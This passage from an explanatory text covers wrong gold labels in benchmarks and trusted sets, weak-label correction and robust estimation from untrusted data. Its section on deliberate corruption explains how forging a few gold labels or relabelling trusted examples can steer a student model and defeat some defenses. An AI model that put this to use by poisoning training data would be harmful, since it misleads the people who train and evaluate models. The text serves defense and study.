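On hard tasks, even specialists make many mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics the specialists had chosen in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of those contained a deliberately inserted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

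In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions used to test AI models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repaired questions had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. About 37% of the mathematics questions that failed the first review had wrong answers.

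GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on questions whose text or answer the reviewers had changed. Some of that increase may come from the review process, which used answers from leading models as evidence. Still, the increase suggests that faulty gold labels can lower a strong model's score by many points.

Selecting examples for difficulty may raise the share of label errors. A benchmark built from images that models get wrong will also include images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a 2026 audit of such benchmarks, estimates that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are wrong. An expert who finds hard cases by selecting gold labels that differ from a good student model's predictions will probably have the same problem.

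### Finding shared mistakes

Rechecking only the answers on which the gold and weak labels disagree misses the mistakes they share. In the example with 30 shared mistakes, the labels disagree on 50 answers, and the gold labels for all 50 are right. The 30 wrong gold labels are among the 210 answers that both the expert and the weak model marked "correct". If the expert rechecked 40 of those 210 at random, using a method that reveals the slip, they would find about six wrong labels.

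*SynthAVE*, a 2026 paper on labels for online products, reports that 67% of the labels on which AI models disagreed were wrong. An expert's review of those labels lowered the estimated error rate of the whole set from 9.5% to 2.1%. Almost all of the remaining errors were in labels on which the models agreed. The 2.1% estimate assumes that the expert made no mistakes.

Automatic searches for wrong labels can help choose what to recheck. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), people confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that a statistical method had flagged. But such searches can miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of scanned documents, reports that one common method caught only 10 to 23% of the wrong labels that people found. The method relies on a model trained on the labels under audit, so the model may have learned their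 systematic errors.

A colleague could test the expert directly by inserting the algebra slip into 20 correct proofs and mixing them with the rest. An expert who overlooks a quarter of such slips has only a 0.3% chance of catching all 20. The test works only for kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of.

Rechecking works better when the expert gets new evidence. Huang and colleagues had AI agents challenge the specialists' labels and give reasons, and the specialists decided who was right. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. But the labels are then no longer independent of AI models. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes as the weak supervisor, their arguments could introduce those mistakes into the trusted set. Where possible, another kind of evidence would be safer, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof by computer.

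Skipping the correction does not solve this problem. A student trained only on the weak model's labels learns the same mistake, and the final test scores it as correct because it uses the faulty gold labels.

### Deliberate corruption

Someone who wants to mislead the student gains much more from changing a gold label than a weak one. In the running example, each of the 400 gold labels represents 50 answers in the pool. If a class has four gold labels, making the weak model appear to have labeled one of those examples differently shifts an estimated error rate by 25 percentage points, and the correction applies that rate to every example in the class.

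Learned weights are vulnerable in a similar way. In the earlier example, a proof weakly labeled "correct" resembled three bad trusted proofs and one good one, so the vote went against its label. An attacker who relabels two of those bad proofs as good reverses the vote for this proof and every similar one in the pool, without having to change the pool itself.

Zeng and colleagues found that some defenses fail when very little of the trusted set is corrupted. One method uses 100 trusted images to detect tampered ones. It caught 99.95% of the tampered images when the trusted set was clean, but only 3% when the trusted set contained a single tampered image.

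Checking the data by hand is only a partial safeguard. People were better than automatic methods at noticing changed labels, but still missed many. When attackers altered the images slightly without changing the labels, people did little better than chance.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) prove what can be learned when much of the pool is corrupt but a few checked examples are genuine. They assume that a share α of the pool comes from the true distribution and that an adversary may choose the rest. If half of the data are genuine and the other half are a shifted copy, no method can tell from the data alone which half is genuine, but a method can return two answers, one of which is close to the truth.

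For estimating an average, their algorithm returns a list of roughly 1/α candidates. If the genuine data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at least one candidate is within a constant times

σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

of the true average, given enough data. Bad data that resemble the genuine data can do little harm, and bad data that differ a lot form clusters of their own, which the algorithm can separate.

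The checked examples are then used to choose one candidate from the list. The number needed grows only as log *m* for a list of *m* candidates, and in some settings one is enough. If at least 51% of the pool is genuine, the algorithm can return a single average without any checked examples.

These guarantees are much weaker for training a classifier. Charikar and colleagues note that their bound for a simple linear classifier is practically meaningless, because a classifier that gives every answer a 50% chance satisfies it. The weak labels in the running example also fit the assumption badly, because the correctly labeled answers, though 80% of the total, are not a random sample. They include too few hard answers that are incorrect. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, a 2025 follow-up, points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, which also limited how much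 a few checked examples could help.

The proofs assume that the checked examples are genuine. When a method needs fewer of them, each one has more influence on the result. If a method uses a single checked example to choose its answer, anyone who can forge that example can control the choice.

The expert can limit this power by dividing the gold labels into groups, preferably by who supplied them, and computing the correction separately for each. Three forged labels can spoil at most three groups, so the median of a dozen estimates would stay within the range of the unspoiled ones. Each estimate will be noisier, however, because it uses fewer labels. Leaving out one annotator's labels at a time can also show whether the result depends on that person. If nobody can find out where the gold labels came from, the expert should train without them and collect a new set for the final test.
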